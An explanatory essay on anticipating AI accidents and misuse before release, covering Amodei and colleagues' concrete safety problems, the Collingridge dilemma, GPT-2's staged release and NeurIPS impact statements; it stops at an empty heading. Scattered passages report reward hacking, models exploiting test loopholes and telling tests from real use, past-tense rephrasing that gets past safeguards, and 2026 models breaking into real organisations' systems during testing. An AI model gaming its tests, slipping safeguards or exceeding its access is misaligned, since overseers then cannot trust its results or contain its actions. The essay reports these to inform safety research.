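# Safety precautions in AI research: anticipating accidents and misuse before release

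## What precaution at the research stage means, and the argument for it

Precaution at the research stage of artificial intelligence (AI) means looking for possible accidents and misuse while people are still planning, funding, training or testing a system, and changing the work in response. The alternative is to wait until the system is in practical use and respond to the harm that users and bystanders report. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, says in *Safety Critical AI*, a description of one of its programmes, that precaution can begin as early as the research stage, without waiting for an incident. In 2021 the coalition published six recommendations for anticipating harm when publishing AI research, and Meta's AI division later cited them when it released OPT-175B, a large language model.

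### Accidents and misuse

An accident is unintended harm that comes from the way people designed, trained or tested a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. If a company made such an adjustment so that its chatbot would sound kinder, and a patient fell ill after following the chatbot's unsafe advice, that harm would be an accident.

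Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with a system or a published result. A fraudster might ask the same chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank. Bengio and colleagues count scams, fraud and blackmail among the well-documented criminal uses of AI, though there is little systematic data on how common they are. A developer can reduce accidents by changing what the model learns, but a model that writes the fraudster's letter is working as intended. The ability to write clear letters is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, so the developer also has to think about who will ask for them and why.

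Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the accident side an early systematic treatment. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that a useful discussion of accidents did not need superintelligent machines, because ordinary machine-learning methods already raised problems that researchers could study by experiment. They illustrated five of them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

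- **Negative side effects.** A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room knocks over a vase in its path.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns reward for an office free of messes disables its own vision, so that it finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** A robot that learns by trial and error puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
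- **Distributional shift.** Cleaning habits that worked in the office become dangerous on a factory floor.

To prevent accidents like the broken vase, Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty for change, under which the robot earns less reward as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) grows between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. Such a robot would resist every change, including the changes that other people make. A more careful baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had followed a passive policy, π_null, such as standing still. But stopping abruptly is hardly passive for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. In 2016, the field had a list of mechanisms and a set of open questions about each. The list is still relevant ten years later, when Bengio and colleagues report that models more often exploit loopholes in the tests that developers set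 them, a failure similar to that of the robot that blinds itself.

### Where in a project people can act

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into data collection, two phases of training, integration into a product, release and later monitoring, and note that these steps overlap and repeat. Researchers choose an idea and seek funding before these steps, and someone can make a safety decision at every stage.

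| Stage | What happens | A safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researchers choose a problem and an approach | Whether a narrower system could bring the same benefit with less danger |
| Funding | A company, agency or foundation reviews the proposal | Whether to make the money conditional on an account of possible harms |
| Data | The team collects and cleans training examples | Which dangerous material to leave out |
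| Training | The model acquires broad knowledge, then earns rewards for wanted outputs | Which behaviour to reward |
| Testing | Staff and outside experts probe the model | Whether the test environment can reach real systems |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model | Which files and tools the model may touch |
| Publication or release | Others gain access to the method or the model | Whether to publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or keep them and offer access online |

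Internal deployment, when a company uses a system it has not released, is the stage outsiders see least. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have systems more capable than any they offer the public, and policymakers know little about how the companies use them. A safety rule that applies only at release would not cover this stage.

### The case for acting early

The argument for precaution at the research stage starts with the fact that a design is easier to change before other things depend on it. In a report quoted in Competition Policy International's *Computer Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought*, computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers make this point about computing research in general, saying that it is far easier to get a design right at the outset than to repair it afterwards. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language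 model safety and misuse* (2022) gives an example. The company's staff recall that they first regarded the language model GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, and so filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than they might have done. Outside developers were building applications on GPT-3 from June 2020, so the choice had reached customers by the time OpenAI put more work into filtering for later models. The stakes of such a choice are larger today because a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after deployment disrupt the operations of everyone who relies on the models.

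Some steps also cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can run the model where nobody monitors it and can train its safeguards away. David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that removing the safeguards can cost as little as 200 US dollars. Published methods spread in the same way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that if several research groups could release the same hazardous system, the least cautious group decides for all of them, even when most of the others think the risk is too great. This part of the argument is strongest for open publication. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw or alter it, provided that nobody steals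 the weights or leaks them, as Janků says happened with Meta's LLaMA model.

Training and testing can hurt people who have no part in the project. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads killed a pedestrian. According to Janků, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious compared with its competitors. Software tests can affect outsiders too. In 2026, models under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations. Precautions that start at release come too late for these harms, which can happen even if nothing is ever released.

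If developers wait for incidents, they learn of a danger only after someone has been harmed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose asking what could go wrong before anything has. Environmental history does offer a respectable case for waiting. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, with a good deal of success. He adds that catching up works only where there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Whether AI meets that condition depends on the harm. An epidemic that a misused model helped to start would, unlike a spam campaign, continue after the misuse stopped.

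### The Collingridge dilemma

All of this assumes that people can tell early on which design choices will matter. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, doubted this in 1980, in an objection now named after him. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that a society can control a technology in its early stages but knows too little then about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Parson explains that a technology's effects appear only as people adopt it and adjust their lives to it, and that companies and users meanwhile acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

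Past forecasts about the internet support this objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes predictions that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap citizens in echo chambers and that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets. Later research found a much more complicated picture of echo chambers and modest effects, if any, from targeted advertising. A government that had acted on those forecasts would have misdirected its effort. Bengio and colleagues call this problem in AI policy an "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while acting late leaves people exposed to harm.

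Collingridge still thought control was possible, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out. His remedy, in Genus and Stirling's account, was to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. This requires much less foresight than predicting a technology's effects. A laboratory that cannot predict how others will use its model can still see that online access is easier to withdraw than published weights. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two other ways around the dilemma: rules flexible enough to follow new evidence, and early study of the different futures that a technology might bring.

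Parson's reply draws on the record since 1980. He argues that effective control needs both knowledge of the risk and the power to act on it, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Nobody could calculate every path to a nuclear or aviation disaster, but operators built in redundant layers of protection, and in his view both industries have managed their risks well. The risks of early genetic engineering and high-energy particle colliders were even harder to assess, but they were easier to control because they came from the research itself. Funders could review proposals and attach conditions, authorities could impose a moratorium, and the scientists concerned formed a small community whose members could debate the risks among themselves. If Parson is right, people have the most power to control a risk at the research stage, even though they know the least about it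 then.

He acknowledges that the experiments may have avoided disaster through good management or only through luck. He also lists AI among the hard cases, because the name covers many different activities whose effects depend on how people choose to use them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford this, and a small number of actors is easier to supervise. But most of them are companies, which do not depend on a public agency for each grant. These companies hold most of the means of control, but they also have the most to lose from delaying a release for more tests, which can reduce their market share.

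### How far basic research is from any use

A mathematician who proves a theorem about learning algorithms can hardly predict how criminals might use it. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, an essay on innovation policy, gives the example of a commercial product built on years of public and private work in hardware and software. The people who did that work probably did not foresee the product, and regulation came later. The transformer is a similar case in AI. It is the network design behind most leading models today, but it greatly improved machine translation before it was used in chatbots. A reviewer who asked its inventors about misuse would have been asking about translation software. The essay adds that failing to innovate is also irresponsible, so demanding foresight that nobody has risks harm by holding back useful work.

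The objection is sound for the theorem but weak for training a large model, which produces a finished, usable system. GPT-3, for example, went from research artifact to commercial service without becoming a different model. It seems reasonable to increase precaution as research gets closer to use. *Artificial Canaries*, a study of early-warning signs for AI, takes roughly this view, recommending that anticipatory work concentrate on applications close enough to deployment for people to influence them but whose effects have not yet appeared.

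### Iterative deployment as a rival view

OpenAI trusts experience more than forecasts. Under its principle of iterative deployment, the company releases gradually more capable systems and learns from how people use each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this principle on the view that AI improves continuously, which would make today's system the best available guide to the next one and give society time to adapt. If AI instead jumped in one step from toy problems to transforming the world, developers could only practise for that moment and treat present systems with great caution.

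OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3 contains the best evidence for this position. Its staff had prepared for the dangers that earlier research had stressed, such as misleading political content. They then detected and stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing models, and its account covers only the misuse it noticed.

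It also describes a good deal of work before release. OpenAI analysed risks in advance, started with a small group of users, reviewed proposed applications and capped the rate of use. In its later statement, the company writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it expects some future models may carry risks too great for general release. People still dispute how much a developer should rely on learning from use. This method works when the first harms are small, visible and reparable, and the developer still controls the model. It fails where a single misuse could be catastrophic, and it does not help people whom a test has already harmed.

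Testing before release also has failings. Bengio and colleagues report that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get past a model's safeguards, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In one medical setting, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Supporters of iterative deployment can take such findings as proof that only real use reveals a model's faults. Janků instead concludes from the weakness of tests that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build, and demand safety guarantees before development starts.

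### What evidence would decide

Part of this disagreement can be tested. Researchers could compare dated forecasts with later incidents and count how many serious harms had been described beforehand in enough detail to design a safeguard. A high share would answer Collingridge's doubt, at least for AI. They could also check whether milder incidents usually precede severe ones of the same kind, since gradual release gives adequate warning only if they do. Developers could test early precautions as OpenAI tested its length limits, by checking whether violations fell, and weigh the result against the delay to useful work.

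Companies hold most of the necessary records. Developers know which safety problems arose in training and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points of agreement among AI researchers across the world, asks policymakers to set up reporting by the developers of the most capable models, so that researchers have evidence to work with. Several jurisdictions have begun to require disclosures and incident reports, but as of February 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered these measures too recent to judge how useful they would be.

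## GPT-2 in 2019: holding back a language model for fear of misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because its staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released four versions of increasing size while it and outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. Axios reported in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that it knew of no earlier case in which a major research organisation had kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

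### An earlier call to foresee misuse

A year earlier, 26 researchers had described the danger in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They asked what attacks people could carry out with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. They excluded accidents and considered deliberate harm to computer systems, to people and buildings, and to public debate. Their work grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017.

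Much of Brundage and colleagues' reasoning concerned the cost of an attack. In spear phishing, a fraudster studies one victim's job and friends, then writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim knows. This works better than sending everybody the same email, but the labour limits how many people the fraudster can reach. An AI system that did the research and writing would let the fraudster reach many more people, including those whose language the fraudster doesn't speak. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected familiar attacks to become cheaper and more frequent. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as convincing imitations of a particular person's voice, which most people cannot produce unaided. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that relied on AI.

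The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" asked researchers to let possible misuse influence what they worked on, and to contact the people concerned when they could foresee a harmful application. It also asked whether scientists should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, as computer-security researchers do to give a software maker time to fix a flaw. But it warned that other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, and that a company could cite misuse to justify secrecy that really protected its competitive position. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write the report, were among the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement.

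### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on one task, predicting the next word of a text. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training text came from 8 million web pages. OpenAI found these pages by following links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

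GPT-2 continued a user's opening text in the same style. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half of the attempts produced a reasonable passage, and the best stayed coherent for a page or more. GPT-2 also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

Experts disagreed about how large an advance this was, and the results of a test called LAMBADA show why. In this test, a model has to predict a word that depends on a long stretch of preceding text. One way to score it is by perplexity:

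PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ))

Here *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave the *i*-th correct word, and *N* is the number of words. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. GPT-2 scored 8.6, while the previous record was 99 and people score about 1 to 2. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, uses this result to defend the decision to withhold the model. The share of words predicted correctly improved much less, from 59% to 63%, while people get more than 95% right.

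OpenAI named four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages. In one worrying demonstration, its staff had already fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to write Amazon reviews that matched a chosen star rating.

The laboratory published a small version of the model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code, and the weights of the full model. The staff called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, admitted they were not sure it was the right decision, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

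### Nine months of staged release

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI decided to publish increasingly large versions only in May, when it revised its original position. It published the last one on 5 November, the same day The Next Web ran *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Other material published |
|---|---|---|
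| February | 124 million | Code for generating text; technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement; a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

(OpenAI's first posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

OpenAI paused between releases so that people could study each version and look for harm before the next one appeared. When it decided to publish the May version, it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of model, how soon others would build something similar, what legitimate users wanted, and how much misuse might be going undetected. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions privately with partners, and by August it had agreements with four research organisations. Cornell University studied whether readers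 believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined possible use by extremists. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors could identify the model's output after fine-tuning.

In August 2019, OpenAI reported an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked the better samples, because the researchers wanted to imitate a disinformation campaign with a human editor. The result therefore probably overstates how convincing GPT-2's text was without that selection.

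By November, Cornell researchers had compared three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point credibility scale. OpenAI gives average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It treated the last small rise as a reason to publish, since the full model was hardly more convincing than the version already public. This comparison is reasonable for a single step, but a developer who always compares the next model with the last one released could reach a dangerous model through a series of small increases, each of which looks acceptable. Staged release also needs a limit on total risk, and OpenAI did not state one for GPT-2.

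In August, the staff estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for practical use, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. This gap has a large effect on false alarms. Suppose a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990.

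In November, OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the staff considered this too low to rely on a detector alone. They recommended combining it with human judgement and with information about who had posted a text and how. They published the detector to help other researchers, while acknowledging that it would also help adversaries learn to evade it.

The Middlebury researchers showed that one of the feared misuses was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it generated propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this text, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

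### What the critics said, and how OpenAI replied

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers criticised the decision, while people in AI policy largely welcomed it as an attempt to develop norms for publishing risky work, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, listed the complaints of academic language researchers, beginning with the claim that the model was nothing special. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked in a post reproduced by The Next Web that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The joke ignores scale, since a person writes one article at a time, while anyone can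 run many copies of a program. The critics had a stronger case about GPT-2 itself, because its output still needed an editor. OpenAI did not claim to be certain of the danger. It argued that researchers would eventually have to decide when to withhold results, as biologists and security specialists already did, and hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study.

Others saw the delay as a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) describes a theory that OpenAI expected more press coverage for an AI that sounded dangerous, and points out that the laboratory had let journalists try the model. But OpenAI could also have acted this way because it wanted a public debate. Its staff did not address the accusation in their later posts of May, August and November. Even if they did want attention, the delay could still have been useful.

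The complaint about open science was more practical. Without the weights and training data, other researchers found it harder to repeat OpenAI's work and check its claims. OpenAI responded with the private partnerships, a standard agreement for sharing models, and about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each combination of model size and settings. Researchers could use these samples to study detection and bias without access to the model, but OpenAI still chose who received the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should make that choice, so that outside examiners wouldn't have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

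The last objection was that withholding the model was futile because others would soon build their own. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version before OpenAI released the full model, to show that a malicious actor could do the same. OpenAI had expected replication, but it had argued in February that withholding the model would initially limit the number of organisations able to publish one like it and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

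Events partly supported this argument. The company Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the larger versions of Grover, a model they had built to generate fake news for research. As of August, OpenAI knew of no public release of a model as large as the full GPT-2. Copying GPT-2 was also harder than the critics implied. One person who had trained a model of the same size reported in an online note, *Addendum*, that it matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

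This restraint ended between August and November, when other developers released larger language models. By November, OpenAI was keeping little from anyone who wanted such a tool, but it still followed its original plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release.

A leak can also cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI at first offered it only through a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

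### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Both sides in this dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI used the phrase "responsible disclosure", which means reporting a software flaw to its maker before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI waited several. The Grover team argued, as security researchers often do, that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it.

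Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these lessons applied to AI. They proposed a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce its misuse. The framework leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so finding that publication would increase misuse is a reason for caution but does not by itself justify secrecy.

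In this framework, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the result themselves or obtained it from one another, or if they lack the skill to use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Whether publication helps defenders fix the weakness depends on what they already know, how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective remedy exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

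When a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that lets an intruder read stored passwords, a capable attacker may well find it too, because software flaws are common and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw lets less skilled attackers exploit it with ready-made code, but it also shows the browser's maker exactly what to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. If the maker learns of the flaw before the public does, defenders gain more than attackers. Delaying publication gives the maker time to write the patch, and the delay can end when the patch is ready.

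A government could probably have trained a model like GPT-2 on its own, but a small group of spammers probably could not. Publishing the weights would spare the spammers the cost of training and the need for expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging only by the most capable attackers, since states may be the hardest to affect. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. Each laboratory could say this about the others, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

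It is less certain how useful GPT-2 would have been to the spammers. The weights and code were enough to generate text, and the Middlebury experiment showed that fine-tuning could adapt the model to a cause. But a propagandist still had to select the better passages and find a way to reach readers. GPT-2 would have saved some labour, but perhaps not much.

The two cases differ most on the defenders' side. The weakness in GPT-2's case was people's habit of treating fluent writing as a sign that a person wrote it. This habit is useful in ordinary life, and no software update can remove it. Warning the public also has a drawback, because readers who grow suspicious of everything will distrust true reports. The defenders best placed to act were large platforms such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and would probably have discovered the same methods without OpenAI's help.

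Publishing the weights helped people build detectors, which was OpenAI's stated reason for releasing the full model. But attackers can use detectors too. The Grover team found that when they discarded every article their own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Some platforms may also decide against checking every message because of the expense and the risk of wrongly accusing users.

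The framework therefore supports disclosing the browser flaw after a short delay much more strongly than it supports publishing GPT-2's weights. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. GPT-2 probably did little harm, because its text was still poor. But OpenAI's delay had no equivalent of the finished patch, so nobody could say in February what had to happen before the full model would be safe to publish.

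### Why the absence of observed misuse settles little

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing, but had found no code written for the purpose and no actual instances. OpenAI's supporters can take this finding to mean that the precautions worked, and its critics that there was never any danger.

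The finding fits both accounts about equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer either. It also fits a third, in which some misuse took place and nobody noticed. Synthetic text isn't labeled, the best detector was unreliable, and successful propagandists don't disclose their methods. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its staff reported the finding on the day they released the full model, so they had observed only the smaller versions and whatever copies other people had made. Those observations could not show what would happen once everyone had the full model, or what would have happened if OpenAI had published it in February.

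During the nine-month delay, researchers learned that readers found GPT-2's text believable and that extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms, and the coalition issued recommendations on the subject in 2021. But researchers did not produce a detector that met OpenAI's own standard, so the delay improved knowledge of the problem more than protection against it. This was a modest benefit, though the delay probably hindered other researchers only a little.

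### The predictions of 2018 in the light of later events

Misuse of the kinds that Brundage and colleagues feared did follow, and their prediction about voices came true quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case, reported in the press in 2019, in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, which is another habit that a software patch cannot change.

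The evidence on fraud is less precise. Criminals do use AI for scams, which confirms the direction of the forecast, but Bengio and colleagues noted a shortage of systematic data. It is therefore unclear how far AI has reduced the cost of a personalised attack or increased the number of victims, which was the core of the argument about spear phishing. Brundage and colleagues' scenarios can't be scored strictly, because they attached no probabilities to them and said they did not intend them as definitive forecasts.

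The 2018 group was also right that AI systems would become able to break into computers with little human help. In 2026, models did this to real organisations during safety tests, without a criminal directing them. The group had considered only attackers who would use this ability on purpose, because it had left accidents out of its study.

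## Asking researchers to foresee harm: impact statements and review before funding

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was one laboratory's judgement about one model. In 2020, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked everyone who submitted a paper to consider how the work might affect society. By that stage, the research was nearly finished. Around the same time, Stanford University began to withhold certain AI research grants until a panel had examined each project's risks.

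### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

NeurIPS required researchers to include a "broader impact" section discussing the possible positive and negative consequences of their work for society. The organisers explained that the field should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products (quoted in Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*). The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. Peer reviewers could flag a paper for a separate team of ethics experts.

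The official guidance was short and did not make clear whether describing a dangerous use in detail could count against a paper. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

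### What the researchers wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose contributors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and other ethical questions.

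To find out how many researchers had declined to answer, Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out, but 74 of the short statements were ambiguous, so the true share could be from about 7% to 11%. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for papers on optimisation, but only 2% for applications and 1% for research on the social aspects of machine learning. Researchers evidently found the question easier to answer when their work was closer to practical use. Still, three-quarters of the theory papers attempted an answer, though the conference allowed them to opt out.

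The statements used more positive language than negative. Words related to "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Words related to "strength" were about twice as common as words related to "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because a researcher can name a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of the positive words. Word counts also cannot show whether a harm is plausible or relates to the paper.

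For that, somebody had to read the statements closely. Nanayakkara and colleagues put the papers in random order and sorted passages from the statements into themes, stopping after 300 statements because new ones added little. These were some of the most and least common themes:

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
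| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency, the most common theme, is mainly a technical property. Some researchers explained that a faster method would save energy or let poorer laboratories use it, but others treated speed as good in itself and never mentioned who would benefit.

Nanayakkara and colleagues describe impact statements that range from specific to generic, though they did not count how many were specific. One team discussed in detail how its work might affect parole decisions. Another listed fields where its method could be useful without explaining what it would do there. A third described the benefits of its work, then added that any reinforcement learning method, including its own, might have military applications. Readers learn nothing about that particular paper from a caveat that applies to the whole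 field. Other researchers argued that their method only improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. That may be right about a single paper, but small improvements accumulate. OpenAI's comparison of successive GPT-2 versions had the same weakness.

About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. About 21% included advice on using the work, or AI in general, safely and effectively, such as checking a method's assumptions before relying on it or having a person review its output. Only 24% indicated who should act on the researchers' recommendations.

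The statements had little chance of changing the work they described. Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude that researchers most likely wrote them late in their projects, partly because the conference announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced. In a small survey that both studies cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked for outside help.

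The requirement brought some benefit. An earlier study of influential machine-learning papers had found that researchers almost never openly discussed benefits or harms to society, but in 2020 most NeurIPS authors at least tried to. The statements also recorded which dangers the field recognised, and so which ones it might be neglecting, though they came from a narrow group of people. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, and only three had an author at an African one. Ashurst and colleagues consider a single year, with so little guidance and warning, too short a trial to show what impact statements could achieve.

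### Why a checklist replaced the statement

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the programme chairs for 2021, announced the change on 26 March in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the chairs had considered a survey of authors, a workshop on the subject and similar efforts in other fields. The chairs concluded that researchers wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. In its ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) presented the checklist as a consolidation of the previous year's effort.

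Most of the checklist concerned good scientific practice, such as whether others could reproduce the results. In one question, NeurIPS asked researchers whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Its instructions said that answering "no" or "n/a" was generally not a reason for rejection, and encouraged researchers to justify their answers.

Asking only about negative effects was an improvement, because researchers could no longer satisfy the requirement with a list of benefits. However, the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed one additional page, but researchers could use it for anything, so writing about misuse still left less room for results. The change also made it harder to study what researchers foresee, since they may now discuss harm anywhere in a paper.

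### What conferences require in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS has kept this arrangement. In its 2025 answers to authors, it said that they did not need a broader impacts section but should still consider potential negative effects, and that any discussion had to fit within the page limit. The 2026 rules repeat this and make the checklist mandatory.

By 2026, the NeurIPS code of ethics gave researchers much of the guidance they had lacked in 2020. NeurIPS asks them to consider whether foreseeable uses of their technology could injure people, open security vulnerabilities or help someone commit fraud. It refuses papers whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. If a model has a high risk of misuse, researchers should release it with safeguards that control its use. Reviewers may flag a suspected violation for an ethics committee, whose members can comment on the paper. Only the programme chairs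 can reject it, in extreme cases. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that they should generally reward researchers, not punish them, for being open about possible harm, which resolves some of the confusion of 2020.

Conferences on language technology have adopted a similar system. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and also expects papers to discuss potential effects on society. The service announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, and continuing at later ACL conferences. Readers can then compare a team's answers with its paper. This may discourage careless answers, though publication comes too late to change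 the research.

### How Stanford's review works

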